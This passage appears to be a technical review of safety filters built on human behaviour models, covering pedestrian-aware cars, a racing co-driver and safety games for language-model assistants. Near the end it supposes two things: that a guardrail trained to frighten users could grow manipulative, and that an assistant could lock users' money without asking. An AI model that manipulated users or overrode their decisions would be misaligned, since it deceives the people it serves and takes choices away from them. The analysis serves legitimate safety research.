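The margin g still depends only on the physical situation, because a wrong belief does no harm until it leads to a collision. But each human action now has two effects. It moves the person, and it changes the car's belief, which determines what the modelled person may do next. (The full version also requires the car to reach its destination and allows for sensor noise.)

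The guarantee depends on what Hu and colleagues call the inference hypothesis. Every action the person takes must belong to at least one type to which the car already assigns enough probability. If this holds and V is exact, a car that starts with V ≥ 0 never enters the failure set. Setting ε to zero keeps every type in the bound and reduces the method to an ordinary worst-case analysis.

A type that falls below the threshold can return if its probability rises again, and the game accounts for this. A car that permanently discards unlikely types is not protected if one of them becomes likely again.

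### A pedestrian or a Segway rider

In the team's main example, a car drives along a road that someone is crossing on foot or on a Segway. Eighteen numbers describe the situation: five for the car's motion, two for the person's position, two for the probabilities that the person is walking or riding a Segway, and nine for the probabilities of nine possible goals along the roadside.

In the overhead view, a pedestrian can move up or down across the road at speeds of up to 2 m/s, while a Segway rider can only move down, at up to 8 m/s. Both can also drift along the road at up to 0.75 m/s. In the version Hu describes in 2026, the threshold for the two classes is 0.2. The goals need a lower threshold because nine equally likely goals have a probability of only 11% each. One of the 2023 tests uses 0.05.

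Leaving the goals aside, suppose the belief in "Segway" is 0.25. Both types are above the threshold, so the car guards against any crossing velocity between 8 m/s down and 2 m/s up the road's width. If the belief falls to 0.15, only the pedestrian type remains above the threshold, and the car guards against at most 2 m/s in either direction. The farthest the person could move down the road's width in one second is then two metres instead of eight, so the car may be able to pass in front of them.

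The car updates its belief by Bayes' rule, using a bell curve for each type centred on the middle of its speed range, which is 0 for a pedestrian and 4 m/s down for a Segway. If both curves have a standard deviation of 2 m/s (a value chosen here for illustration), a single observation of somebody moving down at 1.4 m/s, an ordinary walking pace, is enough to lower the belief in "Segway" from 0.25 to 0.15.

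A Segway rider moving slowly looks the same. Suppose the rider then speeds up to 8 m/s, which the simulated person can do instantly. A single observation raises the car's belief in "Segway" to about 99% and immediately restores the wide bound. But if the car observes the rider five times a second, the rider has already moved 1.6 metres by then, and the analysis allowed for only 0.4. The car may now be in a state where V is negative, from which no manoeuvre can guarantee safety.

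In this simple version, the promise that a discarded type can return is weaker than it seems. If the two bell curves are equally wide, moving down at exactly 2 m/s leaves the belief unchanged, and every other speed available to a pedestrian lowers the belief in "Segway". Once that type is discarded, it can return only through a movement that the proof assumes won't happen. Goals can return more easily because the movements that fit different goals may overlap.

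### An opponent that learned to keep the car guessing

The team could solve a simplified version, with five state variables, almost exactly on a grid. The table compares four approaches over 1,000 simulated trials. In the last column, the person could also take actions from types that the car gave a probability as low as 5%, although the car's threshold was 20%.

| How the car treats the possible types | Failures | Average time | Failures if the person breaks the inference hypothesis |
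|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts the likeliest type | 11% | 4.5 s | 16.4% |
| Permanently discards unlikely types | 3.1% | 5.2 s | 3.7% |
| Always guards against every type | 0% | 6.3 s | 0% |
| Belief-space game | 0% | 4.7 s | 3.3% |

The belief-space car was nearly as fast as the car that acted on its best guess, and it never failed while the hypothesis held. When the pedestrian's behavior violated the hypothesis, it was only slightly safer than the car that permanently ruled out unlikely pedestrian types.

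The full example has eighteen variables, far too many for a grid, so the team trained two neural networks against each other by trial and error, one controlling the car and the other the person. The person's network was rewarded for making the car fail, and the simulator kept the person's actions within the car's current bound.

This opponent learned to deceive the car. In one trial, it spent more than four seconds alternating between movements typical of a pedestrian and of a Segway, so the car couldn't rule out either. The car responded by turning left. To keep threatening a collision, the opponent had to move up, which a Segway can't do in this model. This revealed that the opponent was a pedestrian, who could move down at only 2 m/s, so the car turned right and passed safely in front.

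The full example also produced many more failures:

| Simulated person | Trusts the likeliest type | Permanently discards unlikely types | Guards against every type | Belief-space game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive, within the car's bound | 40.7% | 31.2% | 22.3% | 5.7% |
| Deceptive, free to leave the bound | 62.5% | 51.3% | 8.1% | 36.4% |
| Hostile, but trained without beliefs | 5.2% | 1.5% | 7.4% | 1.0% |
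| Heads imperfectly for a goal | 10.3% | 6.0% | 5.2% | 0.5% |

An exact solution would reduce the first figure in the last column to zero for every safe starting state. The 5.7% therefore comes at least partly from replacing the exact solution with a neural network, and Hu and colleagues say the learned version has no theoretical guarantee. The car that guards against every type should also do better than it does here. It mostly got stuck too, and with the deceptive person it crashed or ran out of time in 85% of trials.

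The same car failed less often when the deceptive person was free to leave the bound (8.1%) than when they weren't (22.3%). A worst-case opponent would cause at least as many failures with more freedom, so the person who was free to leave the bound was not the worst case, at least for that car.

The 2026 paper reports the first row as a safety rate of 94.3% for the belief-space filter and 77.7% for one that ignores beliefs. It also gives task completion rates of 99.8% and 37.6%, but these appear to count only timeouts as incomplete. If crashes count as incomplete too, the 2023 figures give 94.1% and 15.4%.

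The method can recover from a wrong initial belief. In one trial, the car initially assigned a 92% probability to the person not crossing, and every other goal was below the threshold. The person crossed anyway and later reversed abruptly, which violated the inference hypothesis, but the belief-space car still got past safely. The two less cautious cars crashed in the same situation, and the fully cautious one ran out of time. This is only one example, and the 36.4% in the table is a better guide to what happens when a hostile person violates the hypothesis.

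Hu and colleagues also tried the method with a neural network that forecasts 64 possible paths for another driver, which brings the state to 200 numbers. The simulated driver learned to intercept the car by making small movements that sharply shifted the forecasts. A planner that only replanned with each new forecast crashed. Wang and colleagues credit belief-space filters with reducing conservatism in scenarios from Waymo's recordings, but the 2023 evaluation centres on one junction and gives example runs instead of failure rates.

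### Certifying a filter by counting crashes

Nobody can prove by inspection that a large neural network has learned V correctly, but designers can test it and work out how much the results allow them to claim. Lin and Bansal (2023) give a simple procedure for this in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*. The designers draw N starting states at random from the learned safe set, simulate the system from each one, and count the number of runs, k, that end in failure.

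Suppose the true failure rate were ε, which here means a rate and not the belief threshold. The chance of seeing k failures or fewer would be

sum over i from 0 to k of C(N, i) · εⁱ · (1 − ε)^(N − i)

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of N. If this chance is at most some small β (here a probability, not the drone's model confidence), the designers can say with confidence 1 − β that the failure rate is no higher than ε. The method is equivalent to the conformal prediction used for crowds.

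With no failures, the sum is (1 − ε)^N. To support a limit of 1% at 99.9% confidence, the designers need 0.99^N ≤ 0.001, which takes 688 runs. If one run fails, they need 920 in total. Simulated runs are practical to repeat after every software change, unlike the road tests that the Mobileye team rejected.

Tolerating a few failures can also make the safe set much larger. In Lin and Bansal's example with three simulated cars, accepting a certified safety level of 99.974% instead of 99.999% increased the set's volume by 45%. But the failure rate is an average, like the coverage of the crowd margins, so a car could stay within a 1% limit even if it always crashed when somebody stepped out right beside it, as long as that was rare.

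### Leaving out the cases the car is likely to misjudge

Hu applied this procedure to the pedestrian example with 20,000 runs of ten seconds each. The car failed in 438 of them, which certifies a safety level of 97.34% at 99.999% confidence.

Most of the failures happened because the car inferred wrongly and the person did something outside its bound. This occurred in 475 runs, and the car failed in 338 of them (71%). It failed in only about 0.5% of the other runs.

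The standard way to raise the certified level is to require a higher value of V before the car relies on the filter, which shrinks the safe set everywhere. Hu reached 98.7% this way, but the smaller set also excludes many situations in which the car would have inferred the pedestrian's intent correctly.

Hu's alternative excludes starting situations in which the car is likely to misjudge the person. A separate neural network, trained on a million simulated starts, predicts whether the person will stay within the car's bound for the whole run. The designers certify the filter only for starts that pass this check, and the car repeats the check before relying on the filter.

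| | Standard method | Only where inference looks reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in 20,000 runs | 438 | 107 |
| Failures in which inference was wrong | 338 | 101 |
| Certified safety level | 97.34% | 99.21% |

The highest failure rate consistent with the test therefore falls from 2.66% to 0.79%, with no extra certification runs. Training the extra network takes many more simulations, but Hu notes that modern forecasting software often produces a confidence score that could serve the same purpose.

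Part of the gain comes from rejecting the hard cases. The extra network rejected 4.67% of starts in a separate test. After a rejection, the system either switches to a more cautious filter or hands control to a human driver. The certificate doesn't cover what happens next, and a driver taking over just as an unpredictable Segway rider approaches may not do any better. But the standard method had to reject far more starts to match the new method's certified level.

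Even a 0.79% failure rate is roughly one failure in 127 encounters, which would be intolerable on a real street. But the simulated person was trying to cause a crash, so the rate is useful mainly for comparing filters and doesn't predict how often the car would fail around ordinary pedestrians.

### The certificate covers one simulated person

Certification relies on a count over 20,000 encounters between the car and a pedestrian, so V doesn't have to be exact. In Hu's test, the same trained opponent played the pedestrian every time. Hu states that the guarantee applies to encounters with that opponent and is not a worst-case guarantee against all pedestrians.

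In the 2023 trials, the belief-space car failed in 0.5% of encounters with a person who was simply heading somewhere, and in 36.4% of encounters with a deceptive person who could leave the bound. A certificate based on the first person would show a failure rate about 70 times lower than one based on the second, for the same car.

Hu argues that testing against a hostile opponent is still useful because less aggressive people will typically cause no more failures. This is plausible, and the 0.5% figure supports it. But a person can be dangerous without being hostile. Someone who drops their phone in the road and turns back for it may accidentally move outside the car's bound, and an opponent confined to that bound during training had no incentive to learn such a movement.

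The certificate also assumes that the actions of the car and the person don't change the distribution of encounters. This matters little in the simulation, because each run already includes the filter and the opponent's reaction to it. With real people, the assumption means that the certificate doesn't cover shifts caused by the interaction itself. Hu suggests using the fixes developed for crowds, which have the weaknesses already described.

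Designers could replace the trained opponent with a range of simulated people based on recordings, and report a failure rate for each. This would show which kinds of people the car handles badly, though it would not prove safety for everyone either. Tests with volunteers on a closed track could then show whether the simulated people behave like real ones. The riskiest tests could use a soft dummy or a large safety distance.

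### Making people show what they intend

When the car turned left to see how the pedestrian would react, it was probing. Human drivers probe when they edge towards the next lane to find out whether anyone will let them in.

In *Information Gathering Actions Over Human Internal State*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) simulated a car that learned to find out whether another driver was paying attention by drifting towards the driver's lane, braking slightly in front of them, or creeping into a junction. The planner rewards each action by how much it is expected to reduce the car's uncertainty, measured as entropy. Even odds between "attentive" and "distracted" have an entropy of 1 bit, and 90% confidence in either has 0.47 bits, so an action that takes the car from even odds to 90% confidence reduces entropy by 0.53 bits.

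The probing car identified the driver's state more accurately than a car that only watched, which sometimes reached the wrong answer. This was true both in simulations and in a driving-simulator study with real people, some of them distracted by their phones.

These probes work by creating a small hazard. An attentive driver slows down, but a distracted one keeps coming, so the test puts distracted drivers most at risk. Sadigh and colleagues included collision avoidance in the planner's reward, but only as one term in a weighted sum. With the wrong weights, the planner could accept a higher risk of a crash to get better information.

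Chen, Hsu and Lee (2018), in *Guided Exploration of Human Intentions for Human-Robot Interaction*, measured the benefit and the risk of probing separately. Their car had to find out whether a driver was aggressive or conservative, and the simulated drivers were based on recordings of ten people. When there was plenty of room, probing got the car to its goal sooner, and fewer than 2% of runs included a near miss, in which the cars would have collided within a second at their current speeds. When the cars started close together, probing still saved time but caused many near misses. At a junction, the near-miss rate exceeded the 35% that an older study had found in everyday traffic. Participants said they felt unsafe when the car changed lanes so close to them.

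The team's remedy was to let the car probe mainly where a careful human had done so. For each combination of situation and action, the software counts how often an expert driver chose that action. It then multiplies the reward for information by

(0.05 + n) / (5.05 + n)

where n is the count. An action the expert never took earns 1% of the normal reward, one taken five times earns about half, and one taken 20 times earns 80%. This greatly reduced near misses in the dangerous situations and kept the time savings in the safe ones. It depends on having a good expert, though. In *Internal State Estimation in Groups via Active Information Gathering*, a 2025 study of probing in groups, people steered a simulated agent to test another agent's personality, and 40% of them caused more than three collisions.

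A planner can also probe without a separate reward for gathering information. In *Active Uncertainty Reduction for Human-Robot Interaction*, Hu and Fisac (2022) had a car consider what it would learn from each action as it planned ahead, so it probed only when the information should improve its driving. In one simulation, it approached another car along the middle of the road, where it could learn which lane the other driver preferred and still escape to either side. The driver then changed preference, and the probing car swerved clear, while the cars using planners that didn't probe all crashed.

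The planner outperformed the others, but collisions still occurred in up to 15% of trials with the least cautious settings. It was also too slow for a real car, because planning each 0.2-second step took 0.48 seconds on average with one other person present and about four seconds with three. The tested version did not guarantee safety, because it penalized the planner for exceeding the collision limit but did not prevent it from doing so.

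The belief-space game handles this better in principle. The car probes only if it can stay safe whatever the person does in response, within its bound on what they can do. Information is useful in the game only because it helps keep the car safe. A learned version inherits the errors of its neural network, and a probe can be unsafe if the bound is wrong. If the car has wrongly ruled out that the person is on a Segway, it may turn towards somebody who can move four times as fast as the bound allows.

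Some tests can reveal an intention without threatening anyone. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026) look for situations in which people with different goals would act differently. Pancakes and muffins both start with mixing batter, so watching somebody stir reveals little about which they are making. A robot that helps the cook reach the step where the recipes differ sooner can learn which it is from the cook's next ordinary action. In a cooking task and a game of hide-and-seek, this approach identified people's goals earlier and more accurately than the methods the team compared it with.

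A car could do something similar by slowing down well before a crossing. A pedestrian who wants to cross would then probably start while the car still had plenty of room to stop, and one who is waiting for a friend would stay put. Slowing down delays the car by a few seconds, whereas swerving towards somebody to see which way they run would save time but put them in danger.

Designers can limit the more alarming probes by changing the failure set. In the pedestrian example, the set contains only collisions and leaving the road, so the car may still frighten someone or even cause them to move into the path of another vehicle. Adding every state in which the car is within a second of hitting the person would prevent it from using a near miss as a test. At 8 m/s, the car would then have to stay more than eight metres from anyone standing in its path.

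## Assistants whose own user is the unpredictable person

Some systems have to protect the person using them rather than a bystander such as a pedestrian. That user may ignore the help, misunderstand it or do something rash with it. How much such a system can guarantee depends largely on whether it can overrule its user, which a co-driver in a racing car can do but a chatbot that gives advice can't.

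### A co-driver that shares the wheel

*Safety with Agency* (Lidard et al., 2025) puts a safety filter between a human driver and a simulated racing car. The driver uses a real steering wheel and pedals to race around the Silverstone circuit in Assetto Corsa, a realistic simulator. The failure set contains every state in which the car is off the track or touching another car. The margin g is the distance to the edge of the track or to the nearest car, whichever is smaller.

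A barrier filter normally needs a model of the machine, because it has to predict where each action will lead. The team had no such model of the simulated car. They trained a neural network by trial and error to estimate Q(x, u), the smallest margin that will ever occur if the car takes action u now and drives as safely as possible afterwards:

Q(x, u) = min{ g(x), max over u′ of Q(next x, u′) }

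The simulator produces the next state, so the software doesn't have to calculate it. After each step, the software records the state, the action, the margin and the next state, and adjusts the network so that the two sides of the equation agree more closely. The safety value V(x) is the highest Q of any action available in state x.

The network learns little about danger from most ordinary driving, and the simulator starts every run with the car standing still. The team therefore had other software drive the car at speed for up to 25 seconds and then push it towards danger, for instance by choosing the action with the lowest Q. Sometimes the software held the throttle fully open, because inexperienced drivers often brake too late. Training took more than three weeks because the simulator runs only in real time.

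During a race, the filter allows any input that satisfies

Q(x, u) ≥ γV(x)

where γ is 0.7. Suppose that the safest possible driving would keep the car at least 10 metres from failure, so V is 10. The driver's input must then have a Q of at least 7. If full throttle scores 2 and the filter's own choice, hard braking, scores 10, the filter tries 2,000 mixtures of the two and uses the one closest to the driver's input that reaches 7. A last-moment filter would not intervene until V fell to zero.

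The adjustment would count as gradual only in racing. Because the filter acts 30 times a second, the condition would allow V to fall by two-thirds in a tenth of a second.

The mixtures also compensate for errors in the network. When the filter searched all possible inputs using Q alone, the results were not safe enough. As with the other learned filters, Oh and colleagues don't claim a proof of safety.

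### What the drivers thought of it

The team tested the filter on 83 volunteers from their university, most of whom had little or no racing experience. Everyone drove for five minutes without help, then for ten minutes in one of three conditions, then for another five without help. In the middle session, 29 people had the gradual filter, 29 had a last-moment filter based on the same network, and 25 had no filter. The team told everyone they might be getting help from AI, to allow for any placebo effect.

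Drivers with the gradual filter had almost no failures and left the track significantly less often than unassisted drivers. They also collided less often, but that difference was not statistically significant. The difference in safety between the two filters was not statistically significant either.

The filters felt very different to drivers, though. The gradual one intervened for more of the driving time than the last-moment one (30.3% against 19.7%), but it changed the driver's input much less on average (0.184 against 0.305 on the team's scale). Its drivers felt more in control and found the car smoother, and they were more satisfied than either of the other groups.

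Oh and colleagues conclude that the gradual filter doesn't reduce the driver's sense of control compared with having no filter. The evidence for this is weaker than for the other results, because unassisted drivers gave the highest average score for control and a study with 25 to 29 people in each group can easily miss a modest difference.

Drivers may also have come to rely too much on the filters. In the last session, people who had used either filter got slower, while the unassisted drivers kept improving. These differences were not significant, but a longer study should check them, because a driver who depends on the filter is in more danger when it is off.

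The filter needs no human action bound for its own driver because it can change the driver's input, unlike the approach speed of the person in the corridor. This holds even if the driver steers at a wall at full throttle.

The other car is still unpredictable. The team didn't treat it as a worst-case opponent because that would have made overtaking impossible. They accept that they can't guarantee there will be no collisions.

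### Conversation as a safety game

A language-model assistant generates text in reply to its user's messages and doesn't share physical control with them. In *Human-AI Safety*, Bajcsy and Fisac (2024) propose applying the same mathematics to it. They treat a conversation as a system whose state changes with every message, and ask whether the assistant can keep the conversation out of a set of failure states.

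They distinguish a person's values from their needs. Values are preferences that the assistant should satisfy as well as it can. Needs are conditions that must always hold, such as not being injured or financially ruined. The failure set contains every state in which any of the user's needs is unmet.

Designers can write rules for needs that everyone shares, or rely on the model's common sense. Other needs are personal. A user can tell the assistant about a severe allergy, but the assistant may have to infer from the conversation that a subject is traumatic for them.

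The assistant can't observe the user's beliefs or most of their life, so the game uses the assistant's internal representation of the situation, z. The user's possible next actions form a bound A(z) that depends on this representation, much as the car's bound depended on its beliefs about a pedestrian. The recursion is

V(z) = max over u, min over a in A(z), of min{ g(z), average of V(next z) }

where u is the assistant's reply, a is what the user does next, and the average is over what the assistant might then observe. A safety filter then checks each proposed reply as it would check a robot's movement.

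In one of their examples, a child whose parents are out asks an assistant how to make popcorn. If the assistant tells the child to put a bowl in the microwave, it has said nothing false, but the child may choose a metal one. The safe reply specifies a microwave-safe bowl before the child chooses.

### A user who may act at once

Financial advice shows what the method requires. Suppose someone has $12,000 in savings and needs $4,000 of it for rent over the next three months. They ask an assistant whether to buy shares in a small company. They can buy the shares on their phone in seconds, and the shares could become worthless.

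- The state is the conversation so far, including what the assistant knows about the user's savings and bills.
- The assistant's actions are its possible replies.
- The user's actions include their next message and also any purchase, which the assistant may never hear about.
- The failure set contains every state in which the user can't pay the rent, so the margin g is their remaining money minus $4,000.
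- The human action bound is the set of amounts that the user might invest after each reply.
- The fallback is to ask the user to set aside the rent money before doing anything else.

The table shows the lowest margin after each reply under two different bounds.

| Assistant's reply | User may invest any amount | User won't invest money they have been told to keep for rent |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends the shares | −$4,000 | −$4,000 |
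| Refuses to discuss them | −$4,000 | −$4,000 |
| Tells the user to keep $4,000 for rent | −$4,000 | $0 |

If the user could do anything, all three replies have the same value and the safe set is empty, as it is for a corridor robot that can't retreat. Under the narrower bound on the user's behavior, the fallback works but refusing doesn't, because a user who is refused still has the money and the phone and has received no warning.

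The assistant also has to give the warning in its first reply. If it recommends the shares and plans to mention the rent in its next message, the user may buy them before that message arrives.

The guarantee therefore depends on the assumption that people heed the warning. Bajcsy and Fisac suggest a bound of this kind, which could exclude a user who knowingly does something harmful. The assumption is reasonable for most people asking about shares, but not for a compulsive gambler, who may understand the warning and still ignore it.

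The table assumes the worst market outcome, as a worst-case guarantee must, but the published recursion uses an average, which can hide a bad outcome. If the market is equally likely to leave the user $3,000 above the rent money or $1,000 below it, the average margin is $1,000 and the state counts as safe, although the user can't pay the rent half the time.

Bajcsy and Fisac prove that the usual guarantee of a safety filter carries over to conversations, as long as the user's behavior stays within the bound the filter assumes and the filter correctly predicts whether its fallback will work. The proof uses the failure set as the assistant perceives it, which includes every state in which the assistant judges that the user may have been harmed. An assistant that is wrongly confident that the user is unharmed can therefore satisfy the theorem even when the user has been harmed, for example by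 missing a rent payment. Bajcsy and Fisac expect that real systems will support only statistical assurances for the foreseeable future.

### Steering an agent instead of stopping it

Most existing guardrails for language models detect harmful messages and block them. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland et al., 2025) introduces ReGuard, a guardrail that also proposes a safer action. ReGuard is a small language model. Much like the racing filter, it was trained by trial and error to estimate the smallest future safety margin.

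This version drops the assumption that the person acts in the worst possible way. The value function still assumes that the guardrail takes the best action, and treats any human as part of the simulated world. ReGuard therefore learns to handle the people in its simulator, but its safety is not guaranteed with other people.

In the first test, a language model steered a simulated car by reading a text description of the obstacles and choosing left, right or straight on. With ReGuard choosing the actions, the car reached its goal in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%. A guardrail that knew the exact positions succeeded in 85.2%. GPT-5, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, succeeded in 39.5% with its reasoning set to the minimum, although newer models may do better.

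ReGuard was poor at predicting which actions it could not recover from. It flagged beforehand only 56% of the actions after which its recovery failed. The 2024 theorem assumes that these predictions are correct.

The team also compared ReGuard with a guardrail that could only stop the agent. This guardrail had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation ended when it intervened. It didn't get the car to its goal any more often than the unprotected agent did. A real car moving at speed keeps going when it stops receiving commands, so stopping the agent isn't a safe fallback here.

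In the second test, an agent had to get a shopping cart under a $50 budget before checkout by removing at most five items. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, while the untrained model it was built from succeeded with five. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, also succeeded with seven, without special training. Eight carts are too few to show much. Looking ahead matters in this task because an agent that removes cheap items first does nothing wrong at any single step, but runs out of removals while still over budget.

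### When the guardrail can only give advice

The third test is closest to the financial example. ReGuard couldn't operate the controls, but it warned the driver when the driver's intended action looked dangerous. Another language model played the driver, in one version as an ordinary person and in another as one who listens only to urgent-sounding advice.

| Simulated driver | Alone: reached goal / failed | With advice: reached goal / failed |
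|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.9% / 54.7% | 64.2% / 25.4% |
| Listens only to urgent advice | 26.4% / 67.8% | 41.6% / 57.1% |

The advice helped, but a quarter of runs with the ordinary driver still failed, as did more than half of those with the stubborn driver. These runs failed even though ReGuard already had the correct steering choice and only had to get the driver to follow it. The racing filter had almost no failures with real people who could drive however they liked. The two tasks are too different to compare directly, but being able to change the driver's input is an obvious advantage.

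With the stubborn driver, ReGuard learned to stress the danger and write its instruction in capitals, which is sensible just before a crash. The same training could teach a financial assistant to exaggerate every risk, because frightened users are easier to keep inside the safe set. Users might then learn to ignore it, which would be an interaction-driven shift. Bajcsy and Fisac warn that others could misuse methods like theirs to manipulate people, but a well-meant version could also gradually become manipulative.

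### A chatbot that watches for dependence

Some harms build up over many messages that each look harmless. *Shielded Trajectory Sampling for Personalized Relational Safety in Conversational AI* (Picano and Niyato, 2026) models a user's growing dependence on a chatbot in five stages, from using it as a tool to letting it replace human relationships. Only the last stage is in the failure set.

At each turn, the chatbot estimates the user's current stage from cues in their messages and chooses one of five kinds of reply. These range from encouraging companionship to the fallback, directing the user towards other people. A reply is allowed only if it can begin a plan that keeps the user's chance of reaching the last stage below a limit, such as 5% over the next eight turns. The chance must stay below that limit under each of three models of how the user might respond.

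The table shows the share of 600 simulated conversations, each 30 turns long, that reached the harmful stage. The planner looked two turns ahead when choosing each reply. The simpler filter estimated the user's stage from the whole conversation but considered only the next turn.

| How well the fallback works | Planner | Simpler filter |
|---|---|---|
| Well | 2.7% | 3.3% |
| Poorly | 2.7% | 17.8% |

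A chatbot that always gave the most immediately appealing reply led almost every user to the harmful stage. Planning ahead made a large difference only when the fallback couldn't easily undo the damage, just as a robot with weak brakes has to start slowing down earlier.

The chatbot managed this even though its best guess about the user's stage was wrong in 44% of turns. That is encouraging, but the simulated users came from the same family of models that the planner used. The three models differ by at most 25% in their main parameters. Picano and Niyato took some of these parameters from studies of real conversations but chose others themselves, including the basic rate at which users become more dependent. If lonely people feel rejected and grow more attached to the chatbot when it sends them to their friends, all three models are wrong in the same direction. Picano and Niyato say that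 the method still needs testing on records of real users over time.

### How simulated users differ from real ones

Both projects tested their safeguards on simulated people. Developers do this because simulated users cost little and can't be harmed. But the simulated user then serves as the human model. Several recent studies have compared such users with real ones.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people work through 165 customer-service tasks with an AI agent, and had 31 language models play the same customers. The best model scored 76.0 out of 100 for similarity to human users, while people compared with other people scored 92.7.

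The simulated customers were too easy to deal with. Those played by GPT-4o were polite in 49% of their turns, compared with 15.3% for people, and only 1% of their turns were short, compared with 29% for people. Simulators tended to give all the details at once and to quietly try something else when the agent made a mistake, whereas a person might complain. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators, so its failure rate with people was up to 1.6 times as high. These figures cover task completion, and the gap for safety failures could be larger or smaller.

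A simulator can also be less accurate for some groups of people than for others. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested shopping tasks with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Among Americans, the agent's success rate with simulated users differed from its rate with real users by an average of 11.7 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent also completed fewer tasks for the second group (39.4% against 50.6%), a difference that a developer who tested only on simulated users would not have seen.

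Some of the measured error comes from the small number of simulated runs rather than from the simulator itself. The researchers grouped tasks by how often the agent succeeded in five simulated runs. On tasks where it failed all five, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with real American users. But an agent with a true success rate of 20% would fail all five runs about a third of the time, so some of those tasks were probably easier than they looked.

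Better instructions don't reliably fix the simulators. When Zhou and colleagues prompted one to behave more like the people in their study, some of its behaviors improved, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. *AutoSim* (2026) found that simulated users of a search assistant wrote 37.5 words per message, versus 12.8 for real users. No prompt made them hard to tell apart from people, but changing the model's weights closed that gap. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) found a large gap for 24 simulators in coding and writing tasks, and partly reduced it by combining simulators with complementary behaviors.

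A safety guarantee depends on the simulated users' coverage, meaning how often a real user does something that the simulated users might also have done. Simulated users don't have to be typical. The trained opponent that was hard for the car to predict was useful because it behaved unlike any ordinary pedestrian. Politeness and uniformity are bad signs, because they suggest that the set of simulated behaviour is too small. *AutoSim* adds more direct evidence. Before the fix, simulated users' search queries almost never retrieved the same passages as real users' queries.

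### What could limit a user?

People can exceed an assumed walking speed of 1.6 m/s, but robot designers could instead assume the top speed a human body can reach. No similar limit exists for what a user may type, believe or do after reading an assistant's reply.

*Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) imposes a mathematical bound by assuming that each message stays within a set distance of a reference message. This has the form of a human action bound, but nothing prevents a user from writing something further away. A small change in wording can also matter a great deal, since an assistant should answer "I can afford to lose this" and "I can't afford to lose this" very differently.

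*Safety Game* (2025) treats each exchange as a separate game in which the user may either use a reply safely or misuse it. The assistant can't tell which, so it chooses among several candidate replies in a way that works acceptably in either case. These two categories are coarse enough to cover every user, but the assistant still has to estimate how much harm each reply could do, and that estimate is uncertain. Because each game ends after one exchange, the method also can't deal with harms that build up slowly.

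*BarrierSteer* (2026) applies barrier functions to a language model's hidden states, the internal numbers from which it generates text. The paper doesn't claim a worst-case guarantee, because finite training data can't cover every possible conversation, and a hidden state that passes the barrier function's check can still lead to harmful text.

Refusing, an assistant's fallback, is also less dependable than a robot's brakes. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) proves that, at the equilibrium of a game between an attacker and a language model, the model gives a safe reply to every prompt. The proof assumes that refusing is always safe. That is reasonable when somebody asks how to build a bomb, but false when somebody says they are about to send their savings to a caller who claims to be from their bank. Declining to discuss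 financial matters does nothing to stop the transfer, whereas telling them to hang up and ring the number on their card may prevent it.

The game is still useful despite these objections. Designers who use it have to state what they assume about users, and it accounts for what a reply may lead to several messages later, which a filter that only looks for harmful words can't do. But "guarantee" is too strong a word for a system that only gives advice. A developer can honestly report how often people came to harm in a test and who those people were.

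### Limits that software can enforce

Guarantees are much easier to make for agents that act through software, because their actions can have firm limits. Suppose a bank lets a shopping agent spend at most $50 a day, and the user checks the account once a week. The agent can then spend at most $350 between checks, whatever it or the user types. This worst-case guarantee needs no model of the user's intentions and assumes only that the user checks on time.

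The bank has to enforce a spending limit, because the model may misread an instruction in the agent's prompt to spend no more than $50. Asking the user to approve each purchase is useful, but it assumes that the user reads each request, and someone who has approved 40 purchases may not read the next one.

Reversible actions provide a fallback. An agent that moves files to a recycle bin for 30 days can restore them, and one that waits ten minutes before sending an email can cancel it. The protection lasts only as long as the action can be reversed, and some actions, such as revealing a secret, can never be reversed.

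Firm limits like the racing filter's could also help the user with $12,000. If they put $4,000 in an account that requires 90 days' notice, they can't spend the rent money on shares today, even if they ignore every warning. The bank could release only one month's share each time the rent falls due. The lowest margin in the first column of the table then rises from −$4,000 to zero for all three replies.

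The user should decide whether to use that lock. The racing drivers had volunteered, and they could still steer. An assistant that locked users' money without asking, to keep them inside its safe set, would prevent some losses, but it would also stop them from making decisions that are theirs to make. A user who has already arranged to borrow the rent from a sister may have a good reason to invest all $12,000.

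## One pedestrian under five models

A woman is walking along a pavement at 1.4 m/s, and a delivery robot nearby has to plan a path around her. It has to estimate where she could be in two seconds, and its estimate depends on its model of human behaviour. This example and its numbers illustrate how the models differ, not how real pedestrians behave.

| Human model | Assumption about the next two seconds | Area to avoid |
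|---|---|---|
| Any possible motion | She moves at up to 1.6 m/s in any direction | 32 m² |
| Rule of conduct | The same, but she stays on her side of the kerb | 16 m² |
| Probability distribution | Her position follows a bell curve with a spread of 0.5 m | 4.7 m² (95%) |
| Margin measured from data | She ends up within 1.5 m of the forecast | 7.1 m² (95%) |
| Inferred intention, two goals | She heads for the bus stop or the shop | 10.7 m² |
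| Inferred intention, one goal | She heads for the bus stop | 5.4 m² |

At 1.6 m/s she can travel 3.2 metres, so the disc covers 32 m². The rule halves the disc only if she is walking right along the kerb. If she is a metre from the kerb, 22 m² remain.

The bell curve is centred 2.8 metres ahead of her, where she will be if she keeps walking. A circle around that point containing 95% of the probability has a radius of 0.5 × √(2 ln 20), or 1.22 metres. A circle with a radius of the usual 1.96 standard deviations would contain only 85%, because that figure applies to errors along a line.

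In the inferred-intention model, her possible goals are the bus stop straight ahead and the shop directly to her left. The robot assumes that she walks at up to 1.6 m/s within 30 degrees of the direction to her goal, which gives a wedge of 5.4 m² for each goal. If the robot rules out the shop, only the wedge toward the bus stop remains.

These areas treat the woman and the robot as points. If their bodies add 60 centimetres to each radius, the disc grows to 45 m² and the bell-curve circle to 10 m². The cautious disc is then about four times as large as the forecast circle, instead of seven times.

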